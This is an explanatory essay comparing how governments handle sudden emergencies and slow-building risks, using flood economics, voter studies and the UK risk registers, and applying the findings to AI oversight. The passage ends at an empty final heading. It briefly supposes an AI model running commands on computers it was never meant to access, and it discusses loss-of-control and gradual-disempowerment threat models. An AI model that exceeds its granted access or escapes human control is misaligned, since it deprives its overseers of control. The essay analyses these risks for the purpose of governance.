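# Institutions that handle both sudden emergencies and slow-building risks, and what AI oversight bodies could take from them

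## Sudden and slow-building risks, and the parts of an institution that deals with both

Disaster management is the public work of reducing the harm that hazards such as floods, storms and epidemics do to people, and of helping those people when one strikes. Climate policy deals with a change that builds over decades. Governments mostly run the two separately. Jiménez Alonso, in *Slow onset disasters*, notes that disaster work and climate adaptation (changes that reduce the harm from the climate change that does occur) have separate policies, funding and institutions, even though both aim to make communities less vulnerable. The bodies that now oversee artificial intelligence (AI) have to deal with both sudden and slow-building risks. An attack or accident involving an AI system may need a response within hours, while the effects of AI on work, politics and public trust may take many years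 to appear.

### A flood and a rising sea

An acute risk is a discrete event that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a long-term change that erodes safety, the economy or a way of life. Both definitions follow British usage. The UK Government's *About the National Risk Register* introduces a list of acute risks only, and its *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers the long-term ones. Disaster and climate specialists also use the term "slow-onset event" for a harm that emerges gradually. *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the glossary of the UN's disaster office (UNDRR), gives drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as examples. "Slow-onset" describes how a harm arrives, while "chronic" describes a condition that wears something down, even if nobody calls it a disaster. Sea-level rise is both. Organized crime is on the British list of chronic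 risks, but few people would call it a slow-onset disaster.

A river flood is a clear example of an acute risk. The river overflows after rain and recedes within days, and officials can say when the flood began, which streets it reached and what it cost. Sea-level rise is a slow-building risk with no clear starting date. The water rises a little each year, and no single year's rise would make anyone leave home.

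Slow sea-level rise still makes sudden floods more likely. Near a river mouth, a higher sea slows the river's drainage, so the same rain leaves more water in the town. Storms at sea also start from a higher water level. Suppose a wall keeps out water up to 3 meters above today's average sea level. A storm that raises the water by 2.8 meters leaves the town dry, but after 30 centimeters of sea-level rise, an identical storm sends water over the wall. Smaller storms, which are more common, can now cause a flood, so the yearly chance of one rises. If that chance doubles from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage rises from about 26 percent to about 45 percent. These figures are illustrative, but the UK Government makes the same general point about its chronic risks. Climate change makes severe weather more likely and worse, and antibiotic resistance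 does the same for outbreaks of disease.

Disaster agencies have traditionally built their scenarios from past disasters, and Jiménez Alonso warns that a changing climate makes that record less reliable. An emergency planner who leaves sea-level rise to another department will therefore misjudge the risk of floods, and the error will grow each decade.

Official bodies sometimes disagree about whether a hazard is sudden or slow-building. The UN glossary lists epidemic disease as slow-onset. The OECD (2014), a group of mostly rich countries, gave pandemics as its example of a gradual-onset event in a recommendation on critical risks, but the British government plans for a pandemic as an acute risk. Both labels seem defensible, because a virus may take months to spread but a hospital runs out of beds on a particular day. The right label depends a good deal on which of those problems an institution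 has to solve.

### The disaster cycle, and what it leaves out

Emergency managers commonly sort their work into four phases. Mitigation is work done beforehand to reduce damage, such as stricter building codes or a ban on new houses in a floodplain (in climate policy, the same word means cutting emissions). Preparedness covers evacuation plans, drills and training. Response is what rescuers, firefighters and medics do during the event and just after it. Recovery is the rebuilding, which can take years. People draw the phases as a circle because recovery can turn into mitigation. For example, a town that moves its flooded quarter uphill and makes the old site a park is both rebuilding and reducing the damage from future floods.

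The scheme has variants. FEMA's *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management*, a training page from the US disaster agency, lists prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, and treats preparedness as a separate, continuous cycle. But it too is about "recurring events", and its timeline has an incident in the middle.

Slow risks have no distinct incident. UNDRR's *Fast forwarding disaster tracking system to slow-onset events* points out that desertification, for example, has no clear start or end date. Nobody can therefore say when preparedness should give way to response, and it is not obvious when recovery begins. The losses are also hard to add up.

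Native villages in Alaska face both kinds of risk. Permafrost there thaws gradually, while one severe storm can take tens of feet of shoreline. *Alaska Native Issues* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, cites a 2019 assessment in which 73 villages were highly threatened by erosion, flooding or thaw. The villages have also run into two administrative problems. First, the ten federal agencies with relevant programs that GAO reviewed coordinated on single projects but not across the state, and GAO suggested that Congress consider creating a body to coordinate statewide. Second, the agencies committed about $391 million to repairs and protection in Native villages between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, but more than a third of the highly threatened villages got none of it.

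The other problem is that much American disaster aid depends on a federal finding that a disaster has happened, and a village that loses a few feet of land every year may never have a single event severe enough to prompt one. GAO's *Alaska Native Villages*, from 2009, noted that villages might fail to qualify for help because they had no approved mitigation plan or because nobody had declared them a disaster area. There was also no single federal program to help a village move before the ground gave way. The slow pace of the damage does not fully explain why villages miss out on aid, since each of the 20 programs that GAO reviewed for the later report had at least one feature, such as a cost-sharing rule, that could keep a village out.

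Disaster researchers have criticized the cycle for years. In *Stop going around in circles*, Bosher, Chmutina and van Niekerk propose a helix instead, partly to include the root causes that leave some people far more exposed than others. On that view a flood is also a slow-building risk, because people spent decades putting cheap housing on low ground. This is a fair point, and it means sudden and slow risks differ only in degree. Administrative practice has changed little, though. In *From rigidity traps towards reparative disaster governance and management*, Eriksen, Kirschner and colleagues find that the four phases still shape standard policy and lock people into rigid cycles of decision-making.

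### Creeping crises

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, offer better terms for this kind of trouble. They start from an older typology that sorts crises by how fast they begin and end. The Cuban missile crisis began and ended fast. Some crises erupt quickly and have lasting effects, while others build slowly but come to a quick, cathartic end. A creeping crisis both begins and ends slowly.

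Their working definition is a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, is foreshadowed by smaller events, receives varying degrees of attention, and is not adequately dealt with by the authorities. Organized crime in the Netherlands is one of their cases. Experts had warned for years about the country's place in the drug trade, and gang killings had grown more brutal and more public. Politicians made organized crime a priority only after September 2019, when a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, the lawyer of a crown witness, outside his home in Amsterdam.

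The idea is useful because it separates the growth of a threat from the growth of attention to it. If an agency treats a symptom well, the public may relax while the cause continues. UNDRR's *Overcoming barriers to proactive response in slow-onset disasters* describes a similar paradox, in which governments often leave a gradual hazard alone until it becomes an emergency, even though it should be easier to manage than a sudden one because there is time to act.

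Boin and colleagues distinguish creeping crises from familiar problems such as poverty or congested roads, which everyone recognizes and which change little. The British term "chronic risk" is broader and covers threats at any stage of recognition. The definition of a creeping crisis excludes slow threats that officials handle well, so any collection of these crises will contain only failures, which limits what readers can learn from it. The article proposes a concept and a research agenda, not a tested theory, and leaves open who becomes responsible for such a crisis, how to spot one early, and which have ended well.

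### The same distinction in AI

Some AI risks are sudden. Criminals might use AI tools to shut down a power grid, or a model might run commands on computers that its developer never meant it to access. Such an event may be quite small, but it happens at a particular time and has a victim, and someone has to be on call to respond.

Writers on AI catastrophe have mostly had a much larger event in mind. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. In this scenario, a system more capable than any human causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from many AI systems build up and interact, and society becomes less able to absorb shocks until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

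The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex whole affect one another. A local disturbance spreads through the links between markets, infrastructure and political institutions, and feedback amplifies it. Past some threshold, a modest push is enough to cause a large, sudden change. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and job losses. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer trust what they read turn on one another, and governments cannot organize a joint response. In the example of the town behind its wall, the cyberattack corresponds to the storm and the lost resilience to the higher sea. Kasirzadeh also compares the small harms to individual greenhouse gas emissions.

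*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a sudden emergency. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, labor receives around 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI can do most of the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that do not, and wages stop reaching households. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can use their new wealth to shape the policies that might have slowed them down. Eventually, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens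 to them.

In a milder version, incomes hold up while human influence over the economy shrinks. This version may be harder for an overseer to deal with, because growth figures would look excellent throughout.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats both accounts as gradual loss of control and emphasizes that no single agent or defining event is responsible. But the difference between them matters for institutional design. In Kasirzadeh's account, an emergency eventually occurs, and a well-drilled team could respond to it, though perhaps too late. In the account of Kulveit and colleagues, there may never be an emergency, so an agency that acts only on incident reports could handle every report well and still miss the loss of control.

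Neither paper measures how far the drift has gone. Both argue from mechanisms, which critics have disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organize, strike and legislate, and Jedlička expects such conflict to slow, divert or reverse the drift. The objection is serious, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they think that pressure in one part of society would undermine defenses in another. Jedlička instead suggests that fear of advanced AI could itself set off an abrupt social upheaval, much as a rumor of insolvency can ruin a sound bank. A slow risk would then produce a sudden one before the technology had caused its worst harm.

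Another objection is that nobody could track so many small harms at once. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build monitoring and look for early warning signs. That is probably right, but the paper does not work out where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it is hard to know when to act on what the monitoring finds.

### What such an institution needs

Kasirzadeh suggests overseeing decisive risks through central control and emergency response, and accumulative risks through a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do. This proposal covers who monitors the risks, but not who pays for the work or what would oblige anyone to act. General guidance has similar gaps. In January, the OECD (2026) released for comment a revision of its recommendation on critical risks. The revision has five elements: a whole-of-society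 approach to all hazards, a process for assessing risks, action to reduce them, the capacity to adapt to unforeseen crises, and accountability with learning. None of the five headings is about how long-term work gets or keeps its funding.

Six parts of an institution bear on whether it can handle both speeds:

- assessment, meaning how it finds out what is coming and how far ahead it looks;
- a mandate, meaning a legal duty that makes a named body responsible for the slow risk as well as the emergency;
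- money, including money for prevention that the next emergency cannot swallow;
- triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that release funds or start an action once they are met;
- international machinery, for harms that cross borders;
- protection from being cut, since work that pays off in thirty years has to get through thirty annual budgets and several changes of government.

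## Why emergencies crowd out slow risks

Officials usually postpone work on slow risks rather than decide the risks do not matter, because an emergency needs the money and staff today and a slow risk will look much the same next year. Political scientists have studied this mainly through disaster budgets, which let them compare government spending before and after a flood. They disagree about the cause. The answer matters for institutional design because a remedy for voters' distrust may not help an overworked agency.

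### A project that outlasts its sponsor

Suppose a city has a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that does $10 billion of damage. The expected loss, or long-run average, is $100 million a year. A $400 million project would halve the damage, saving an expected $50 million a year. Over 30 years the savings come to $1.5 billion, nearly four times the cost. Over a mayor's four-year term they come to $200 million, half the cost. A mayor who counts only the years before the next election will turn the project down.

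In those totals, a dollar saved in 30 years counts as much as a dollar saved now. If the city discounts future dollars at 4 percent a year, 30 years of savings are still worth about $865 million today, so the project remains a good buy.

The mayor's position is worse than the averages suggest, because there is about a 96 percent chance that no such flood comes during the term and voters see only the project's cost. Even over 30 years, the chance of no flood is about 74 percent. Most cities that build such a project will therefore save nothing in that time, while a minority will save $5 billion in a single flood.

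### What American voters rewarded

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters give politicians a reason to behave like this mayor. They combined county records of presidential votes from 1988 to 2004, federal disaster spending, and damage from events such as storms, floods and earthquakes. Relief meant money for the consequences of a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand on measures such as flood control, firefighter training and hurricane planning, including what disaster agencies call mitigation.

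Their method compares each county with itself over time. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

vote share of the president's party = county's usual level + national swing + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The first two terms remove lasting differences between counties and anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The coefficients b and c show whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more money than usual in the three years before the election.

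An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 on average. For preparedness spending, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Federal spending also favored relief, averaging $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

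Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the neglect cost. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million nationally, was associated with 0.105 percent less damage in the following cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Preparedness measures such as flood walls keep reducing damage in later cycles, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than early ones. Assuming 6 percent depreciation and 4 percent interest a year, Healy and Malhotra estimated the savings over all future cycles at about $15 per dollar.

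Researchers often quote the $15 figure, but the standard error on the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra point out that the next project would probably return less. Still, the bottom of the range is well above $1, and benefit-cost studies of US mitigation grants, which a later section covers, offer a separate check.

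The title calls voters myopic, but the results do not show impatience in the ordinary sense. Relief paid in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief paid over three years. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so credit going to the wrong president cannot fully explain the neglect. Their response did depend on who got the money. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so prevention may go unrewarded for much the same reason as debris removal.

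If voters mainly reward payments they receive themselves, a government can still fund prevention in two ways. It can pay individuals directly for some preventive work, such as raising their houses. Or it can take the yearly decision away from politicians with a set-aside, a rule that reserves a fixed share of one budget for another purpose.

A large disaster can temporarily change public priorities. Experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, and after the storm the state's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern, though the two polls asked different questions, which probably exaggerates the fall.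 The city had seen a similar pattern after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, which led to a federal levee project due to be finished in 1978. Officials postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the project was unfinished when Katrina hit. Reformers may therefore have only a year or two after a disaster to pass rules that will remain binding once public interest fades.

### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

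Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, showed that fully rational voters could produce the same pattern. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, sets out the main assumptions of their model, which runs roughly in this order:

1. An incumbent learns how likely a disaster is. Voters know less about this.
2. The incumbent may be honest or corrupt, and voters cannot tell which. A corrupt incumbent profits from prevention spending and so wants to spend even when voters would gain nothing from it.
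3. The incumbent decides how much to spend on prevention. A disaster then happens or does not, and relief follows if it does.
4. Voters, who can see the spending and any disaster, revise their opinion of the incumbent and vote.

In an invented example, one incumbent in five is corrupt, and a town needs a flood wall a quarter of the time. Honest incumbents build only when the town needs a wall, and corrupt ones always build. Out of 100 incumbents, 20 honest ones and 20 corrupt ones will build. A voter who sees a new wall should raise their estimate of the chance that the incumbent is corrupt from 20 percent to 50 percent, and would do better with a challenger picked at random. Honest incumbents who want to keep their jobs therefore stop building. A wall is then an even stronger sign of corruption, so corrupt incumbents who want to stay in office stop too.

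In the equilibrium that Gailmard and Patty describe, voters know that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, but would punish one who spent more. They still re-elect these incumbents at very high rates, because an incumbent who does nothing looks no worse than the likely replacement. Relief spending raises less suspicion because everyone can see the damage.

The argument relies heavily on the assumption about corruption, but Hartmann's experiment with voters in Malawi found no evidence that this assumption explained their doubts about prevention. The argument probably still holds with a milder motive. An agency that simply wants a larger budget also has a reason to exaggerate a danger, and voters would be right to discount its warnings.

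On this account, voters already want flood protection but can't tell a necessary wall from a wasteful one, so a campaign to make them care more about floods wouldn't solve the problem. An assessor with no stake in the contracts could help them tell the difference by publishing the level of danger before anyone decides on a project. In the example, both honest and corrupt incumbents would build when the assessor reports a need, so building a wall would no longer raise voters' estimate of the chance that the incumbent is corrupt, which would stay at 20 percent. This works only if voters trust the assessor, which is a good reason to keep risk assessment separate from the agency that spends the money.

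### Impatience or doubt

Voters may also believe that a danger is real but doubt that the government will deliver. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to separate this doubt from impatience. In a 2008 survey experiment, they asked Americans about a reform of Social Security, the public pension program, that would modestly raise taxes and cut benefits now to avoid much larger tax increases and cuts later. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that without the reform the crisis would come in 5 years, and others read that it would come in 40.

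*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), the researchers' summary of their work, reports that support was nearly 20 percent higher for the version with the early benefit. The researchers found little sign that people placed a low value on the future or worried that they would die before the benefit arrived. When they told some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" and easy to carry out, the effect of timing shrank. In an early version of the study, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), people who trusted the government to use resources wisely showed no detectable preference for early benefits, while people with little trust were highly sensitive to timing.

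The evidence about the reassurance is stronger than the evidence about trust, because the researchers could vary what people read but not how much they trusted the government. Trusting people may differ from others in ways the statistical controls miss. The experiment also covered only one program in one country, and trust may matter less elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra found that timing made no difference, but Jacobs and Matthews suggest that the two-year variation in that study may have been too small to reveal an effect. A 35-year gap is closer to the timescale of sea-level rise.

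Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, attribute doubt about governments' long-term promises to two problems. Agency loss occurs when officials don't do what the people they act for want. Time inconsistency occurs when a government makes a promise that no longer suits it, or its successor, when the time comes to keep it. A fund that builds up over decades is especially exposed, because each new government finds more money in it that could be diverted to other uses.

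Institutions can reduce that exposure. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the revenue went into a ring-fenced trust fund, which the law reserves for a specific purpose. Respondents were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. Simple plans probably help too, as does early construction, because money already spent on a levee is harder for a future treasurer to divert.

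### Evidence that voters do reward prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) offer the most direct challenge to the idea of the myopic voter. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69 percent said the government should put spending on disaster prevention first, while 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

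The same survey included questions about hypothetical governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention, others had done so to pay for relief, and others had left spending alone. The electoral gain from spending more on prevention was 3.3 times the gain from spending more on relief. Respondents also did not see the risk of corruption as an especially good reason to prefer relief, which counts against Gailmard and Patty's explanation, at least in the United States.

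Because people may overstate their support in surveys, Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve a measure solely about disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The difference means little, because one more defeat would have reversed it. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster, but the results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that the public cares only about relief.

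These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Survey respondents learned exactly what each governor had done, and people voting on a project can read its description on the ballot. In an ordinary election, few people know what the government spent on flood control. Before the 2004 election, federal preparedness spending outside firefighting came to 53 cents per person over three years, which would be easy to miss. Gilens and colleagues therefore blame scarce publicity, along with politicians who misread their voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, based on a survey experiment with state legislators and the public, also attributes the failure to politicians.

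If so, the cheapest remedy is to tell people what the money bought. Short, a co-author of the survey, says in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain the losses it would avoid. These conditions are hard to meet, and the first again raises the problem that voters have difficulty recognizing waste.

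In Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year, participants chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament. The candidates' prevention and relief efforts varied at random, as did the results. Participants rewarded relief efforts more than prevention efforts, but they valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief. There were also signs that they gave prevention more credit after seeing it succeed repeatedly. Hartmann also cites a study of real elections in Brazil, in which voters rewarded the president's party for both kinds of spending after a drought, though more reliably for relief.

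Experience of past disasters may also lead governments to prepare. In *Shocks and Politics*, Bussell asks why some poorer countries prepare well when the theory predicts that they won't. Bussell argues that people who have lived through a badly handled disaster can compare it with the next one, which gives rulers who face serious opposition a reason to prepare. A capable state then enables them to do so. Officials evacuating people before a 2013 cyclone in the Indian state of Odisha found that those in areas hit by the great cyclone of 1999 left readily, days in advance, while others resisted.

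This is encouraging for floods and storms but less so for slow or unfamiliar risks. Nobody can compare how a government handles this century's sea-level rise with how it handled an earlier one, and a body that oversees a new technology has the same problem. That body would have to create its own evidence, for instance by publishing targets and near misses that outsiders can check.

### Work without a deadline

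Even with patient voters and a secure budget, an agency may neglect slow risks because of how it judges and assigns its staff. *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who has several tasks and wants to keep the job. The employer sees results but not the policymaker's ability or choice of action. If a catastrophe is rare enough, the policymaker neglects it and works on whatever looks good when no catastrophe occurs, even though the employer would be better off with the protection. In the flood example, an official with a four-year contract has a 96 percent chance of being reviewed before any flood occurs. An employer can correct for this by inspecting the work through audits and drills instead of waiting for the outcome.

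Deadlines add to the problem when the same people handle both kinds of work. A day's delay in a rescue can kill people, while a week's delay in a 30-year coastal plan does almost no harm. A manager is therefore usually right to move a planner to the emergency desk, but can make that same right decision every week for years and never get the plan written. Any extra time spent on emergencies also comes out of planning. If emergencies normally take 60 percent of a team's time and then grow by half, they take 90 percent, and the time left for long-term work falls by three-quarters. British pandemic planning lost staff to more urgent work in this way before COVID-19, as a later section describes. Neglected slow risks also tend to cause more emergencies, which can leave even less time for planning.

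Criticism also pushes agencies toward emergency response. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had focused more on relief partly because critics concentrated on its failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake in 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. An agency that learns mainly from complaints will improve its response more than its prevention, because people whose homes were never protected seldom know whom to blame.

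A ring-fenced fund does not stop emergencies from crowding out slow risks, since the money can sit unspent while the staff are elsewhere. The agency needs people whom managers cannot reassign without a formal decision, preferably a public one. However, those people may be the best qualified to help in a severe emergency, and a team that never works on emergencies can lose touch with how they unfold. Lending them out for a short period with a fixed return date seems a reasonable compromise. The law can also set a deadline for work on slow risks, such as an annual report to the legislature, although the agency could meet that deadline without doing much beyond writing the report.

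## How governments assess risks on different timescales

Before a government can reserve staff or money for a slow risk, someone has to identify the risk and judge how bad it could get. The UK now assesses sudden and slow risks separately. It scores possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, but the analysis of long-term changes it published in July 2025 has no scores.

### How the UK scores an emergency

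The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a version of it as the *National Risk Register*. The 2023 edition was the first that officials based directly on the classified assessment, leaving out material only for specific reasons such as national security. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and is intended for emergency planners, businesses and charities.

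Every risk has an owner, the government department that deals with the subject day to day. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, sets out the procedure. Officials and outside experts develop a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do, and expert panels with independent chairs challenge the results.

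The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes how assessors score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. A likelihood below 0.2 percent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 percent scores 2, 1 to 5 percent scores 3, 5 to 25 percent scores 4, and anything above 25 percent scores 5. Assessors estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, the economy and essential services.

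The different periods make some scores hard to compare. A cyberattack with a 10 percent chance over two years and a flood with a 10 percent chance over five years would both score 4, but the cyberattack's chance is about 5 percent a year and the flood's is about 2 percent.

The bands are also wide, so a slow trend changes an emergency's likelihood score only when it pushes the emergency into a new band. In the earlier example of the town behind its wall, sea-level rise doubled the yearly chance of a flood from 1 percent to 2 percent. That raises the five-year chance from 4.9 percent to 9.6 percent and the score from 3 to 4. If the yearly chance doubled again to 4 percent, the five-year chance would be 18.5 percent, but the score would still be 4.

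The 2026 register contains 87 individual risks and 8 linked scenarios. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, on the assumption that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms. Scores like these inform practical work such as the government's latest internal review, which checked 23 response capabilities against the worst-case scenarios and, for the first time, had a dedicated team to challenge the findings.

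### Why slow change does not fit

A likelihood score rates how likely an event is to happen within a fixed period. Climate change and population aging are already happening, so both would score 5, which is uninformative. The impact score would be misleading. Five years of sea-level rise does little harm by itself, so an assessor would give a low score to a change that could eventually force whole towns to move.

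Extending the period to 30 years would fix the impact score, but no single worst case would describe the harm well, because the harm depends on what governments, companies and households do in the meantime. The UK Government similarly says it uses a different method for chronic risks because their "systemic and enduring nature" makes probabilistic assessment less effective.

In the upper house of Parliament, the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee had examined the older system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). One member summarized its findings in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023): officials had rarely thought more than two years ahead, and the system was "completely deficient" in assessing and planning for long-term risks and biased against unlikely dangers that would do great harm. In its formal response, the UK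 Government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations.

The method had also failed on a sudden risk that it was supposed to handle well. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the committee, told the House of Lords (2023) that a senior emergency planner had said the assessment was internationally recognized as "a gold standard". The assessment placed pandemics in the highest tier of risks, but planners expected influenza and thought a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people. About 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

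A likelihood score would not have prevented this mistake, because the planners had the right category of disaster but the wrong scenario. The Cabinet Office reports that pandemic planning now includes all five routes by which a disease can spread. It is also reviewing the method, including whether to use several scenarios for a risk, and will apply the lessons starting in 2027.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

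The UK Government describes the *Chronic Risks Analysis* as its first assessment designed specifically for medium- and long-term risks. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, consulted experts and settled on 26 risks in seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The risks include climate change, plant pests, fraud and skills shortages. The analysis has no chapter on one of the 26, the use of end-to-end encryption (which lets only the sender and recipient read a message), because the government was still reviewing its implications.

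For each of the others, the team reviewed the published evidence and asked academics and officials to challenge its interpretation. It then used existing government scenarios to describe possible futures and held workshops where none existed. The chapters separate short-term trajectories from longer-term uncertainties, but they give no overall likelihood or impact score. Finally, the team did impact mapping, drawing arrows between risks that make one another better or worse.

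Hostile acts by foreign governments have the most connections overall, including direct effects on 11 acute risks. Weak international institutions affect the largest number of other risks and vulnerabilities, because countries that cannot cooperate will struggle with climate change, organized crime and the regulation of new technology. The dominance of a few technology companies affects 19 other risks and vulnerabilities, but only two chronic risks affect it. The government concludes that work on other problems would do little to reduce this dominance, so it needs measures of its own.

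These counts are the closest the analysis comes to ranking the risks, but they are a poor substitute for a ranking. An arrow shows whether one risk reinforces or weakens another but not by how much, so a risk with ten trivial effects looks more important than a risk with one enormous effect. A broadly defined risk also tends to have more arrows. The map can help officials find a policy that eases several problems at once, but a finance ministry could not use it to choose between spending on new antibiotics and on critical minerals.

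The document also sets out an exercise that companies and other organizations can run. Staff pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They keep the most challenging scenario and follow its consequences, possibly for 20 years or more. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyberattacks more frequent and severe, firms try to hire more defenders, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many exposed. The exercise can reveal weaknesses that would not show up in a score. But two groups could start with the same risks and reach quite different conclusions, which makes progress hard to track from one edition to the next.

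Each chapter lists example mitigations, but the government warns that these "may not represent current government policy". The standard chapter format has no entry for a responsible department, a target or a deadline. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029. The first edition may therefore remain current for four years, whereas officials update the classified assessment of acute risks on a rolling basis.

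### Where AI appears

The 2023 register described AI as a chronic risk but noted that its implications span chronic and acute risks. The government kept that classification in the 2025 register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

The AI chapter of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It discusses biased decisions, disinformation, job losses and an international arms race, and it links AI to acute risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It warns that automation could reduce income tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a similar change would weaken citizens' influence over the state, but the government treats it as a problem for the public finances. The chapter says monitoring employment is crucial, but it doesn't choose an indicator or a level that should trigger action. It has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI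 system.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included these scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether the national register would include them.

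Another question was about how the government coordinated its departments' preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026) answered for the science and technology department in March, in *Artificial Intelligence*. The answer described research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. The answer did not name any coordinating committee, plan or exercise.

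The July 2026 register added seven risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyberattacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The government linked the new cyber risks to the rapid spread of AI, which can make attacks faster and let less skilled people carry them out. But none of the announced additions was a loss-of-control scenario, and the government's guide to the register still gives the evolving impact of AI as an example of a chronic risk.

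It makes sense to class AI-assisted cyberattacks as acute. In the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the head of Britain's cyber security agency predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period the register uses for malicious acts. Planners can also prepare for a failed water system without knowing whether the attacker used AI, because residents need bottled water either way. This approach works less well if the AI system itself causes the emergency, since responders might have to find out where it is running and how to stop it.

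By October 2026, ministers were preparing for major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist capability to respond to them. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. However, the government had not announced this danger as an entry in its public list of emergencies.

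### Gaps between the lists

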